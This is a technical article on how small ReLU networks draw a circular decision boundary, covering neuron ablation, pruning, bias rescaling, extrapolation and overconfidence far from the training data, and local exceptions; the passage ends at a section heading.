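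The XOR proof does not apply to the circle, because it covers networks without biases, which can't represent a circle. In such a network, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every neuron's output by the same number, so the score cannot change sign along a ray from the origin. Every ray that crosses the disc also crosses the ring, so the network cannot separate the two. The same limitation probably explains another of Braun and Imaizumi's experiments, in which the target boundary was a sine wave and the network learned roughly a straight line.

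### Proofs and observations for circles

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent can learn to tell the inside of a circle, or of a ball in higher dimensions, from the outside. The network size, number of examples and training time stay manageable as the required accuracy rises. But gradient descent trains only the output weights, and the hidden layer keeps its random initial weights. The proof is for networks with smooth S-shaped neurons and a further nonlinear function that limits the output to values between 0 and 1, and for data with the same distribution in every direction.

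With the hidden layer fixed, training only adjusts a single output neuron whose inputs are many random features. The theorem therefore shows that random features can be enough to learn a circle, but it does not describe how training arranges neurons around a disc. Nguyen and colleagues prove how hidden neurons move during training, but only in one dimension. They leave higher dimensions open because a neuron's weights can then rotate as well as grow.

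For a trained hidden layer in the plane, the evidence is experimental and includes Sattelberg's success rates and the hexagons and quadrilaterals that the three-neuron networks formed. *Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths* (Lee and Ye, 2023) constructs networks that mark a convex polygon with one first-layer neuron per side and combine the results in a second layer, and reports that gradient descent converges to these structures. In such a network each first-layer neuron does draw one side of the shape, so the solution that training finds depends on the architecture as well as on the data.

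## Deleting neurons to see what each contributes

A direct way to find out what a neuron does in a trained network is to delete it, which researchers call ablation. They set the neuron's output to zero for every input, leave all the other weights and biases unchanged, and redraw the boundary.

Take neuron 1 out of the three-neuron example, the one whose arrow points right. Its output was ReLU(x), so the score becomes

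score(**x**) = 1 − ReLU(u₂·**x**) − ReLU(u₃·**x**)

Deleting neuron 1 doesn't change the score to the left of the centre, where the neuron was already off, so the three edges on that side stay the same. To the right, the score rises by x. Between −30° and 30° no neuron is on any more, so the score is 1 at any distance and there is no boundary. In the wedge above, up to the vertical kink line, only neuron 2 is on, as was already the case just across that line. The upper left edge therefore continues straight through the old corner at (0, 1.155) to infinity, at an angle of 30°. The lower left edge does the same at −30°. The hexagon becomes an open region that widens to the right, bounded by the chain of three straight pieces that a layer of two neurons can make.

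### The reach of one neuron

The same happens with any ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer. The neuron is off on one side of its kink line, so deleting it changes nothing there. On the other side, deleting it changes the score by the neuron's output times its output weight. The deletion therefore affects a half-plane, which is much larger than a small patch. A neuron in a later layer can affect a smaller region, because its kink line can close into a ring. With a leaky ReLU, deletion also has a weak effect on the "off" side.

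The half-plane can still contain all of the data. For example, the third neuron of the square network is on throughout the square, so deleting it removes one side and moves the other three.

Deleting a neuron can change a point's score without changing its class. Without neuron 1, the score at (0.5, 0) doubles from 0.5 to 1, but the point was already inside. Only points to the right of the centre that lie outside the hexagon but inside the new opening switch class. The number of errors a deletion causes therefore depends on where the data are. The next table uses two thin rings with radii of 1 and 2.5, which have the same proportions as ESIEE's data but no noise. The hexagon just encloses the inner ring.

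| Neurons deleted | Boundary | Outer ring misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hexagon | 0% | 100% |
| One | Open chain of three pieces | 30% | 85% |
| Two | Straight line | 63% | 68% |
| Three | None | 100% | 50% |

The points in the inner ring stay correctly classified throughout, because every deletion raises the score. With one neuron left, the network is the best linear classifier from the first section.

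In a network with one hidden layer, the score is a sum with one term per neuron, so the effects of deleting neurons on the score add up exactly. The resulting errors do not add up this way, and here deleting two neurons causes slightly more than twice as many errors as deleting one. In other cases the mismatch can be much larger.

### A circle classifier with 20 neurons

*Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show* (Hobson, 2022), a series of three LessWrong posts, begins with the node-removal study mentioned in the first section. The network has two inputs, one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs and two outputs, one for each class. It was trained for 20 passes through a dataset of 1,000 random points from the square between −1 and 1. Each neuron has a switch that multiplies its output by 1 (on) or 0 (off), and all the switches were on during training.

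The circle was meant to have a radius of √(2/π), or 0.80, so that half of the square lies inside it. But the code as printed compares the *squared* distance with this number, which gives a circle of radius 0.89 that covers 63% of the square. The larger circle makes little difference to the deletion results.

Hobson plotted the network on the larger square from −2 to 2, which also shows how it behaves where it had no training data. With all neurons on, the boundary was close to the circle. The effect of removing a single neuron depended on which one it was. It could be significant but didn't usually change the picture completely. Removing neuron 14, for example, raised the loss only from 0.117 to 0.119.

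For combined deletions, Hobson kept each neuron with a fixed probability and measured the loss of 1,000 random selections.

| Chance of keeping each neuron | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.88 |
| 25% | 1.03 |

A network that gave every point a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. With half of its neurons missing, the network did worse than this on average, because it gave high probabilities to the wrong class over large areas. The losses varied widely between selections of the same kind, and their logarithms roughly followed a bell curve.

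The map of each neuron's effect on the loss explains much of this. Four of the 20 neurons push every point in the square toward "inside", much as a constant would. Each of the other 16 pushes points toward "outside" if they are far enough out in a particular direction. This lowers the loss on points beyond the circle but raises it somewhat on points just within it. Almost all of the effect on the loss is in a band around the circle, because predictions elsewhere are too confident for a small change to matter.

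Hobson also computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the switches, which can show whether the effects added up. With half of the neurons on, turning up one switch changed the loss at an average rate of −0.048. At that rate, the ten extra neurons kept when going from 25% to 75% should lower the loss by 0.48, and the actual difference was 0.44. The effects therefore nearly added up on average, but not for single neurons. The rates had a standard deviation of 0.34, seven times the size of their mean, so a neuron's benefit depended heavily on which neuron it was and which others were present.

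The effect of turning up a neuron's switch also depended on whether the neuron was already on. When the neuron was missing, a slight increase lowered the logarithm of the loss at an average rate of 0.17. When it was fully on, a further increase raised the logarithm of the loss at a rate of 0.06. Hobson had not expected this, but one would expect it because the score changes linearly with each switch and cross-entropy is a convex function of the score. The first part of a neuron's contribution therefore reduces the loss more than the last part does.

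Hobson's most surprising finding was that when a selection of neurons classified the points well, the neurons left out usually did fairly well too. Hobson suspects that a selection works when its neurons are balanced, with about as many facing up as down and left as right. The full network is balanced, so taking out a balanced selection leaves neurons that are also balanced.

A small example supports this. Six neurons at 60° intervals, each with an output weight of −1/2 and no bias, produce the same hexagonal boundary as before when the constant stays at 1. Deleting every second neuron leaves a closed hexagon twice as large. It still fits inside the outer ring at 2.5, so every point keeps its class. Deleting the other three instead gives the same result. Deleting three adjacent neurons opens the boundary and misclassifies 46% of the outer ring.

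A commenter suspected that opposite selections perform alike only because the network has a single hidden layer. Hobson agreed that larger networks needed testing, but neither of the two later posts reports such a test. The second post covers tracing a network's output back to its inputs, and the third describes deleting neurons from a network with two hidden layers that had learned to separate spirals. Removing half of the neurons at random often made the network misclassify a large part of the plane, but removing those whose output varied least across the data left the picture looking the same.

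### When one deletion at a time misleads

Suppose we replace neuron 1 in the three-neuron example with two copies, each with an output weight of −1/2, which leaves the score unchanged. Deleting either copy alone moves the right side of the boundary from x = 1 to x = 2. The boundary stays closed, and its farthest corners are 2.31 from the centre, so it still separates the two rings. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither copy matters, but deleting both makes the network misclassify 30% of the outer ring.

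*Investigating basin volume with XOR networks* reports a trained network in which two hidden neurons computed the same logical function and each supplied half of the output weight. Removing one broke the classification, and doubling the output weight of the other restored it.

Deletion can also overstate a neuron's importance. Sándor, Pável and Csató (2020), in *Pruning CNN's with linear filter ensembles*, point out that two units may work against each other, so that removing one does harm but removing both does not. Suppose we add to the three-neuron example two neurons that both compute ReLU(x), with output weights of 1 and −1. Deleting the one with weight −1 opens the hexagon on the right, just as deleting neuron 1 does, even though the pair contributes nothing.

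One can measure such interactions by comparing a joint deletion with the separate ones. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use the standard formula

interaction(a, b) = effect(a and b) − effect(a) − effect(b)

Deleting both half-weight copies raises the share of outer-ring points that are misclassified by 30 percentage points, while deleting either copy alone doesn't change it. The joint effect therefore exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 30 percentage points. If the effect is measured on the score instead, this difference is zero, as it is for any two neurons in a single hidden layer.

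With more neurons there are too many combinations to list, since 20 neurons have about a million subsets. A common summary is the Shapley value, the average difference a neuron makes when the neurons join the network one by one in random order. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for neurons and larger units. In the example with the copies, each copy gets credit for 15% of the outer ring, and each of the two single neurons for 35%. Both copies now get some credit, but the average no longer shows that one of them is enough.

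Dixit and colleagues applied the method to networks with 200 hidden neurons that classified MNIST digits. Deleting the 40 neurons that contributed most reduced accuracy to about 50%. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, deleting the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting the other 160 had no effect. How much a single neuron matters therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as the task.

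Neurons in a single hidden layer can overlap, but deleting one doesn't change the others' outputs, because each takes only the coordinates as input. In a deeper network, deleting a neuron can also change the outputs of neurons in later layers. For example, if the three-neuron layer feeds a second-layer neuron that computes ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃), deleting neuron 1 can change that neuron's output because h₁ is one of its inputs.

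Large language models show strong effects of this kind. Gong and colleagues describe three attention heads (units that move information between words) that help GPT-2 small, an early language model, pick the right name to complete a sentence. Deleting all three lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Deleting these backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate deletions added together.

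Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a simpler explanation of why backups seem to switch on when needed. In their account, some later units constantly oppose an earlier one, even in the intact model, and deleting the earlier unit removes the signal they were opposing. To test this, they reduced the signal in steps instead of deleting it. If a unit switched on, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. In 68 of the 81 units tested across four language models, the contribution changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. The linear pattern holds only within the range of values that the signal normally takes.

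### Is zero the right value?

Setting a neuron's output to zero is only one way to delete it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the zero point is arbitrary and that zeros can push a model far outside its usual range of activity. The main alternatives are to replace the output with the neuron's average output or with its output on another input. These remove only what varies between inputs and keep what is constant.

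Zero is a meaningful replacement for a first-layer ReLU neuron's output because the neuron already outputs zero on its "off" side. Replacing the output with its average can be worse. Neuron 1's average output over the two rings is 0.56. Using this value everywhere lowers the score by 0.56 in the left half, where the neuron had contributed nothing. The left side of the boundary moves from x = −1 to x = −0.44, which cuts through the inner ring, and accuracy falls to 54%, compared with 85% for zero. No other constant gives a higher accuracy than zero in this example. Using the average also hides which half-plane the neuron is active in, because the score changes on both sides of the kink line.

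Even so, setting neuron 1's output to zero creates a combination of activations that never occurs in the intact network. To the right of the centre, neurons 2 and 3 are both off only where neuron 1 is on, so after the deletion all three are off there. This does no further harm in a network with one hidden layer, but a second hidden layer would receive inputs unlike any in its training.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish the damage done by removing information about the input from the damage done by "spoofing", which is inserting false information. Spoofing can make the input look like a different one or produce a combination that the later layers have never seen. To minimize it, they replace a component's output with the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, this constant did 11% as much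 damage as zero for the median component, and 33% as much as the component's average output. Most of the damage that the usual methods measured on this task was therefore due to spoofing.

### Pruning down to the smallest network

Deletion can also show whether a trained network contains a smaller one that does the same job. *Investigating basin volume with XOR networks* tested this without retraining. In about 70% of 20 runs, a network with three hidden neurons could lose one of them and still classify XOR correctly.

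Most other studies retrain what is left after the deletion. Sattelberg, studying parity (the extension of XOR to more inputs), trained a wide network, then trained every possible subnetwork of a given size further and counted how many reached 100% accuracy. In a 14-neuron network that had learned XOR, 25 of the 91 possible pairs of neurons did.

Four-input parity is much harder. About 65% of six-neuron networks learned it, compared with 2% of three-neuron networks. About 15% of the successful six-neuron networks contained at least one three-neuron subnetwork that succeeded after further training, so training six neurons and pruning them to three works about 10% of the time.

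Pruning's apparent fivefold advantage comes from having many more attempts. Six neurons contain 20 subnetworks of three, and in the networks where any succeeded, an average of 1.5 did. Across all the trained six-neuron networks, about 1% of subnetworks succeeded, which is no better than the 2% for three-neuron networks trained from scratch. Twenty of those fresh networks would include at least one success about 33% of the time. Pruning is also slower, taking about 140 training runs to find one successful small network if one tries every subnetwork of three, compared with about 50 for direct training. Sattelberg likewise finds pruning less appealing than switching to leaky ReLUs.

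These numbers are also evidence against the idea that the six-neuron network had a finished three-neuron solution inside it. The long plateaus described in the previous section came from training one of these subnetworks further. It started at maximum loss and had to learn the task almost from the beginning.

Choosing which neurons to keep makes a large difference on easier problems. Sándor and colleagues trained networks on a version of XOR that covers the whole plane. Networks of three neurons succeeded in 40.4% of 1,000 runs, and networks of ten in 99.5%. When they cut the ten neurons down to three at random, 39.8% succeeded, about the same as networks trained with three neurons from the start. They then ranked the neurons by importance. To do this, they switched off random groups of neurons, recorded the loss each time, and fitted a linear model with one importance value per neuron. Keeping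 the top three raised the success rate to 83%, or 88% when they removed neurons over several rounds. The trained networks therefore did contain useful neurons, but a random choice was unlikely to keep the right ones together.

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pruned networks trained on the four points of XOR from ten neurons to two. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining neurons to their initial weights and trained again. The two-neuron networks learned the right boundary in 91.5% of runs, against 49.1% for two neurons with fresh random weights. Because this method discards the trained weights, the result is only weak evidence of what the neurons did in the large network. It shows that some neurons started with weights that made training more likely to succeed, and that larger networks have more chances to include such neurons.

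Their best rule was to keep the neurons with the largest product of input and output weights. Ranking by input weights alone gave 83.8%, and by output weights alone 78.6%. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weight leaves its contribution to the network's output unchanged, so neither size is very informative on its own. But weight size can be a poor guide even when both are considered. In Dixit and colleagues' MNIST networks without a weight penalty, a neuron's average weight had almost no correlation with its Shapley value when the network had 50 neurons or fewer.

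## Rescaling the whole boundary, and what happens far from the data

Deleting a neuron changes the boundary on one side of its kink line. Other changes to the weights and biases move the whole boundary at once. In the three-neuron example, raising the output constant from 1 to 2 exactly doubles the hexagon's width in every direction. Along any direction from the centre, the hidden neurons subtract an amount proportional to the distance, so the score takes twice the distance to fall to zero from 2 as from 1.

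This works only because the hidden biases are zero. In the version with biases of −0.5, the long edges are 1.5 from the centre and the short ones are 2. Raising the constant to 2 moves every edge outward by 1, to 2.5 and 3, which changes the shape. An exact doubling requires doubling the hidden biases too.

The general rule is that multiplying every bias in a ReLU network, including the output constant, by a positive number λ magnifies the boundary by λ about the origin. It holds for any number of layers:

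1. For positive λ, ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z).
2. At the point λ**x**, a first-layer neuron of the new network outputs ReLU(w·λ**x** + λd) = λ·ReLU(w·**x** + d), which is λ times its old output at **x**. The next layer then has inputs and biases that are both λ times larger, so its outputs are too, and so on.
3. The new score at λ**x** is therefore λ times the old score at **x**, and one is zero exactly when the other is.

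*On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) uses the same identity for maxout neurons, which output the largest of several linear functions. The rescaled network has the same activation pattern at λ**x** as the original network has at **x**, so the kink lines and linear regions scale with the boundary.

Dividing the first layer's input weights by λ also magnifies the boundary, and this works with any activation function. The two methods differ in how confident the network becomes. Doubling the hexagon's width by changing the constant raises the score at the centre from 1 to 2, and the probability there from 73% to 88%. Halving the input weights instead leaves the score at the centre at 1 and makes the pyramid half as steep.

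Changing only the first-layer biases can shift the boundary. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the neurons' input weights. Subtracting W**p** from the biases **d** turns W**x** + **d** into W(**x** − **p**) + **d**, so the whole boundary moves by **p**. Moving the hexagon 0.5 to the right changes the three biases to −0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Multiplying W by a suitable 2 × 2 matrix also rotates or stretches the boundary without changing the later layers.

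Most changes to the biases do not simply magnify the boundary. The three-neuron example has four biases, which can change in four independent ways. Two shift the hexagon, one magnifies it, and the fourth, an equal change to all three hidden biases, makes it more triangular. In a network with one layer of 20 neurons, which has 21 biases, three independent changes still shift or magnify the boundary, and the other 18 alter its shape.

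### What gradient descent does when the circle changes

Changing one number is enough to enlarge the hexagon, but gradient descent changes all 13 at once. Suppose the target circle grows, and consider only the points that are newly inside, spread evenly at distance 1.2 from the centre. If the first training step raises the output constant by a small amount ε, it also lowers each hidden bias by ε/2 and shrinks the input and output weights by about 0.38ε each.

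All of these changes push the boundary outward. The three edges where one neuron is on move by about 2.3ε and the other three by about 2.8ε, compared with ε if only the constant had changed. The step therefore mostly magnifies the hexagon, but it also starts to turn it into a triangle.

If the circle shifts slightly to the right instead, the points that change class form two crescents, one on each side. Their effects on the output constant roughly cancel, and the hidden biases change in nearly the same proportions as −W**p**. The input and output weights also change, which makes the left edge move about 15% further than the right one. These calculations cover only the first step, and later steps also depend on the points that kept their class.

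No published experiment seems to have tracked a circle classifier's weights or boundary while it retrained on a larger or shifted circle. The closest work is on concept drift, in which the rule that determines the classes changes over time. In *Learning with Drift Detection*, Gama, Medas and colleagues trained a neural network on four circles in turn, with 1,000 examples for each. The centre moved from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.5) and the radius grew from 0.15 to 0.3.

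The final error rate was 23.3%, compared with 22.5% for a method that detects a rise in errors and then trains a new model on recent examples only. Starting afresh therefore helped very little here, but we can't tell from error rates whether the old boundary moved as a whole or changed piece by piece.

In *DDD*, Minku and Yao kept the circle's centre fixed and enlarged its radius from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. In their experiments on this and similar problems, a model that had partly learned the old rule usually did best after a small, sudden change, while a new model usually did best after a large one. But their models were groups of decision trees, so the result may not apply to neural networks. Later work still uses moving circles as test data, for example *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023).

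### Networks without biases

If a network has no biases, as in the XOR proof above, its score scales with the input and can't change sign along a ray from the origin. The boundary therefore consists of whole rays, or cones in higher dimensions, and can't be a circle. In the three-neuron example, the only nonzero bias is the output constant, and the hexagon shrinks to a point as that constant falls to zero.

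*A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) proves that bias-free ReLU networks of any width and depth scale in this way. So if a network's biases start at zero, which is a common choice, training has to change them for the network to learn almost any interesting function.

An extra input can take the place of the biases. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the construction. A first-layer bias b becomes a weight of b on a new input t, and a bias b in any later layer becomes b|t|, which takes two extra neurons per hidden layer to compute. At t = 1, the new network gives the same score as the old one. For the three-neuron example, the new score is

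|t| − ReLU(u₁·**x**) − ReLU(u₂·**x**) − ReLU(u₃·**x**)

Its boundary in three dimensions is a pair of six-sided cones that meet at the origin. The slice at t = 1 is the original hexagon and the slice at t = 2 is the doubled one, so multiplying the biases by λ is equivalent to moving the slice from t = 1 to t = λ.

### Zooming out

The scaling rule also determines how a ReLU network behaves far from the origin. The score at λ**x** is λ times the score the network would give at **x** if all its biases were divided by λ. As λ grows, those divided biases shrink to zero, so any ReLU network behaves increasingly like the same network without biases, and the predicted class depends almost entirely on the direction from the origin.

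Along any ray, the score eventually becomes exactly linear. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) derive this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot enter it again. The ray must therefore eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score changes at a constant rate, which equals the bias-free network's score one unit from the origin in that direction. In the three-neuron example, this rate is between −0.87 and −1 in every direction, so the network classifies all points far enough away as outside.

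The training data constrain these rates only weakly. Suppose all the training points lie within distance 2 of the centre, and we add 2·ReLU(x − 2) to the score of the three-neuron example. The new neuron is off at every training point, so training doesn't change it. But directly to the right of the centre, the score now rises beyond x = 2 and becomes positive again at x = 3. A stray "inside" region starts there and extends to infinity. Far enough out, it covers every direction within 60° of the positive x-axis, which is a third of all directions.

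At the 13% chance calculated earlier, random initialization would give a layer of 20 neurons two or three of this kind. They create a stray region only if their output weights are positive and large enough to outweigh the other neurons. A penalty on large weights would shrink those weights, and a plot that extends past the training square, like Hobson's, can reveal any stray regions.

Trained networks may rarely bend much outside the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions along rays beyond the training range. R² was always above 0.99, so the predictions became linear almost as soon as the data ended. The finite number of linear regions guarantees only that predictions along a ray eventually become linear.

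Xu and colleagues also prove that the difference between the slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. The proof covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error with infinitesimally small steps. In experiments, they found the same pattern in ordinary networks of various widths and depths.

The slopes also depend on which directions the data cover. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated a linear function well when the training points surrounded the origin, but poorly when some coordinates were always negative or one was constant. Training points in a ring around a disc cover every direction in the plane.

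Images of digits cover only a small part of the space of possible images. In *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment*, Skycak trained a network on MNIST and computed the input pattern that most strongly activated each neuron. The patterns looked like random noise. When Skycak instead averaged the training images, weighted by how strongly each one activated the neuron, the averages looked much more like meaningful features. Skycak's explanation is that training adjusts a neuron's response to images like those in the data and leaves its response to other inputs close to where it started. This is certainly true of a pixel that is black in every training image, because its first-layer weights receive no gradient.

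### A wrong score can still give the right class

A network that continues in a straight line beyond its training data approximates a curved function poorly there. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network that has learned the right slope at the edge continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6. A network with sigmoid neurons flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because each neuron's output levels off in both directions.

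A single neuron with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is nearly flat on one side. But a GELU network that fits x² usually contains neurons facing both ways, so its output keeps growing on both sides. At x = 200 and x = −200, the network returned about 1,100 and 1,200, where the correct value is 40,000.

Rocha and colleagues argue that a network extrapolates correctly only if it can represent the target function exactly and the data determine which version of that function is right. For example, a ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and it extrapolates correctly if the training interval includes the corner at zero.

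A circle classifier has an easier task, because only the sign of its score affects the predicted class. Far from the centre, a ReLU network's score can be much less negative than the ideal r² − x² − y² and still have the same sign. In the three-neuron example, the scores are inaccurate outside the training square, but the network still classifies every distant point correctly.

### Confidence that grows with distance

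The size of the score affects the probability the network outputs. In the three-neuron example, the probability that a point is inside the circle is already below 0.05% at distance 10. That confidence is justified for a circle, but a network that sorts images into known categories would be just as confident about inputs that belong to none of them.

Hein and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks with any number of classes, the probability of one class approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost every direction. The theorem assumes that no two class scores have the same gradient in any linear region, which for a single score means that the gradient is never zero. Deleting neuron 1 from the three-neuron example violates this condition and leaves one wedge where the probability stays at 73% at any distance. Hein and colleagues consider such regions very unlikely in a normally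 trained network.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only increases the distance at which this happens. Networks built from bell-shaped functions centred on the training points instead have outputs that fade to zero far from the data, so they assign all classes about equal probability there.

For image classifiers, Hein and colleagues propose filling half of each training batch with noise images and training the network to give every class the same probability on them. They search near each noise image for the version that makes the network most confident, and train on that one. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence on such worst-case noise from 100% to 11%, close to the ideal of 10% for ten classes. Training on the noise images without the search lowered it only to 98.5%. Accuracy on real images hardly changed.

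To test the theorem, they multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. They also clipped the results to valid pixel values and counted how often the confidence was still above 95%. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Data set | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, noise training | Still confident after clipping, ordinary | Still confident after clipping, noise training |
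|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Every network became overconfident at some scaling factor, as the theorem predicts, and on CIFAR-100 the new training did not raise that factor. The clipped images matter more in practice because real pixel values are bounded, and on those images the training helped for all four data sets.

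A later paper, *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), replaces the network's fixed weights with a bell-shaped distribution and averages the predictions over it. With two classes, doing this for the last layer alone is enough to keep the confidence below a limit less than 100%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that this limit can still be far from 50%, because the score and its uncertainty both grow in proportion to distance. For example, if the slope along a ray has a standard deviation half as large as its mean, the confidence levels off at about 98%. The paper proposes adding infinitely many features to the network to remove the remaining overconfidence.

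Large networks do not always become more confident on unfamiliar data. Rocha and colleagues discuss a study by Kang and colleagues, who tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight data sets with shifted inputs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended toward a constant, close to the one that would minimize the average training loss.

Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and so keeps the outputs bounded, and partly to normalisation layers, which limit the activity inside a network. Bounded outputs can't be the whole explanation, because the probabilities in Hein's theorem are also bounded and still approach 1. The studies also differ in how they moved away from the data. Hein and colleagues multiplied inputs by ever larger factors, which eventually puts them in the outermost linear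 regions of a ReLU network, while an unfamiliar photograph has pixel values in the same range as the training images.

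## Local exceptions, and what larger networks do with them

A local exception reverses the predicted class in one small patch and leaves the other predictions unchanged, whereas rescaling moves every part of the boundary. Training might produce such an exception if a point in the middle of the disc is mislabeled.

Suppose this happens at the point **p** = (0.5, 0) in the three-neuron example. If S(**x**) is the sum of the three ReLUs, the example's score is 1 − S(**x**), which is 0.5 at **p**. A network with two hidden layers can make it negative there:

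score(**x**) = 1 − S(**x**) − ReLU(1 − S((**x** − **p**)/0.1))

The last term is a small copy of the example's six-sided pyramid, centred on **p**. Its height is 1 at **p** and falls to zero on a hexagon whose corners are 0.115 away. It lowers the score at **p** from 0.5 to −0.5. The predicted class changes wherever the small pyramid is higher than the old score, in a patch with a radius of about 0.05. The score is unchanged at distances greater than 0.12 from **p**.

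This network needs eight neurons. The first layer has the original three neurons, plus three whose kink lines pass through **p**. In the second layer, one neuron passes S(**x**) on unchanged, since S is never negative, and the other computes the small pyramid. The number of weights and biases rises from 13 to 35. Each additional exception needs four more neurons, three in the first layer and one in the second.

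A pyramid of height H and radius R, placed where the old score is s, reverses the class within a radius of about R(1 − s/H), so H must be greater than s. At the centre of the hexagon, where the score is 1, the pyramid above would only bring the score down to zero. Small exceptions also have to be steep. The slope here is 10, compared with 1 for the original pyramid, and an exception half as wide would need a slope of 20. Steep slopes require large weights, so a penalty on large weights discourages steep exceptions.

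### Reversing a patch with one hidden layer

Although a single hidden layer can't confine a change in the score to a bounded patch, it can reverse the predicted class in one. Three neurons can make a ridge:

ReLU(z + 1) − 2 ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1)

This function equals 1 at z = 0 and 0 when z is below −1 or above 1. If z is the distance from a line through **p**, divided by 0.1, the function forms a ridge 0.2 wide that follows the line across the whole plane. We then subtract three such ridges from the example's score, each scaled to a height of 0.2, with their lines crossing at **p** at angles of 60°.

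- At **p**, the three ridges together lower the score by 0.6, from 0.5 to −0.1. The class changes within about 0.03 of **p**.
- Away from the crossing, each ridge lowers the score by at most 0.2, so points that had a higher score than that stay inside.
- At the edge of the hexagon, where the score was close to zero, the ridges cut six notches up to 0.2 deep.

If the disc has a radius of 0.8 and the ring lies outside the hexagon, the notches fall in the gap between the disc and the ring. Only the points near **p** change class, although the score changes along three endless strips. The ridges take nine extra neurons, compared with five for the two-layer version. With more ridges, each could be lower and the notches would be shallower.

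### How far one training step reaches

These constructions show that exceptions are possible, but training has to reach them in small steps. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, measure how far a single step spreads. They update a network on one input **x** and compare the change at another input **x′** with the change at **x** itself:

spread = |change in score at **x′**| / |change in score at **x**|

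They call a network locally elastic if the spread is large for similar inputs and falls gradually as the inputs become less similar.

In the three-neuron example, a small gradient step that lowers the score at (0.5, 0) has a spread of 1.2 at (1, 0), on the right edge of the hexagon, and 0.4 at (−1, 0), on the left edge. The step therefore pulls both edges inward, the right one more than the left, which shrinks the hexagon instead of making a hole in it.

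The eight-neuron network behaves differently because it already has neurons devoted to the patch. After a training step at (0.52, 0), the spread at (1, 0) is only 0.03 if the factor of 10 that makes the small pyramid steep is in the second layer, as assumed here. Putting that factor in the first layer instead leaves the score unchanged for every input, but the spread at (1, 0) becomes 0.79. Two networks with identical boundaries can therefore respond very differently to the same training example.

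He and Su tested very wide networks on two artificial data sets in three dimensions. One is two closed curves that twist around each other. The other is one diamond-shaped wall inside another, roughly similar to the disc and the ring. For pairs of points in the same class, they compared the spread with the distance along the curve or wall. The table gives the correlations, where −1 would mean that the spread falls linearly with distance.

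| Data | ReLU network | Linear network of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Twisted curves | −0.97 | −0.48 |
| Nested walls | −0.92 | −0.14 |

On the twisted curves, the average spread was 0.44 for the ReLU network and 0.68 for the linear one. A typical step on one point in the ReLU network therefore moved the scores of other points almost half as much, so the changes were only partly local. Neurons that switch off completely are not essential, since a network of sigmoid neurons gave a correlation of −0.99 on the same data.

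For a wide layer with random weights, where only the hidden layer trains, He and Su derive an approximate formula:

spread = (**x**·**x′** + 1)/(|**x**|² + 1) × share of the neurons on at **x** that are also on at **x′**

For a linear network, only the first factor remains. Applying the formula in the plane to a step at (1, 0) gives these values:

| Other point | Linear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
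| (2, 0) | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU reduces the spread, but the score still changes more at (2, 0) than at the training point. So in a wide network with random weights, the change from one step is far from confined to a small patch.

Training seems to make the effect more local. The neural tangent kernel treats a very wide network's response to training as fixed. *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) reports that, in He and Su's experiments, models based on this kernel were much less locally elastic than real networks, though more so than linear models.

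The evidence from images is mixed. He and Su used the size of the score changes to sort handwritten fives and nines into two groups, without giving the network labels that distinguished them. With a convolutional network, one version of the measure sorted 97.6% of them correctly and another 50.1%. They also updated a large image classifier on pictures of tabby cats. In a rank test, predictions changed significantly more for tiger cats than for warplanes, but the average relative change they report was larger for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4).

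### When training fits wrong labels

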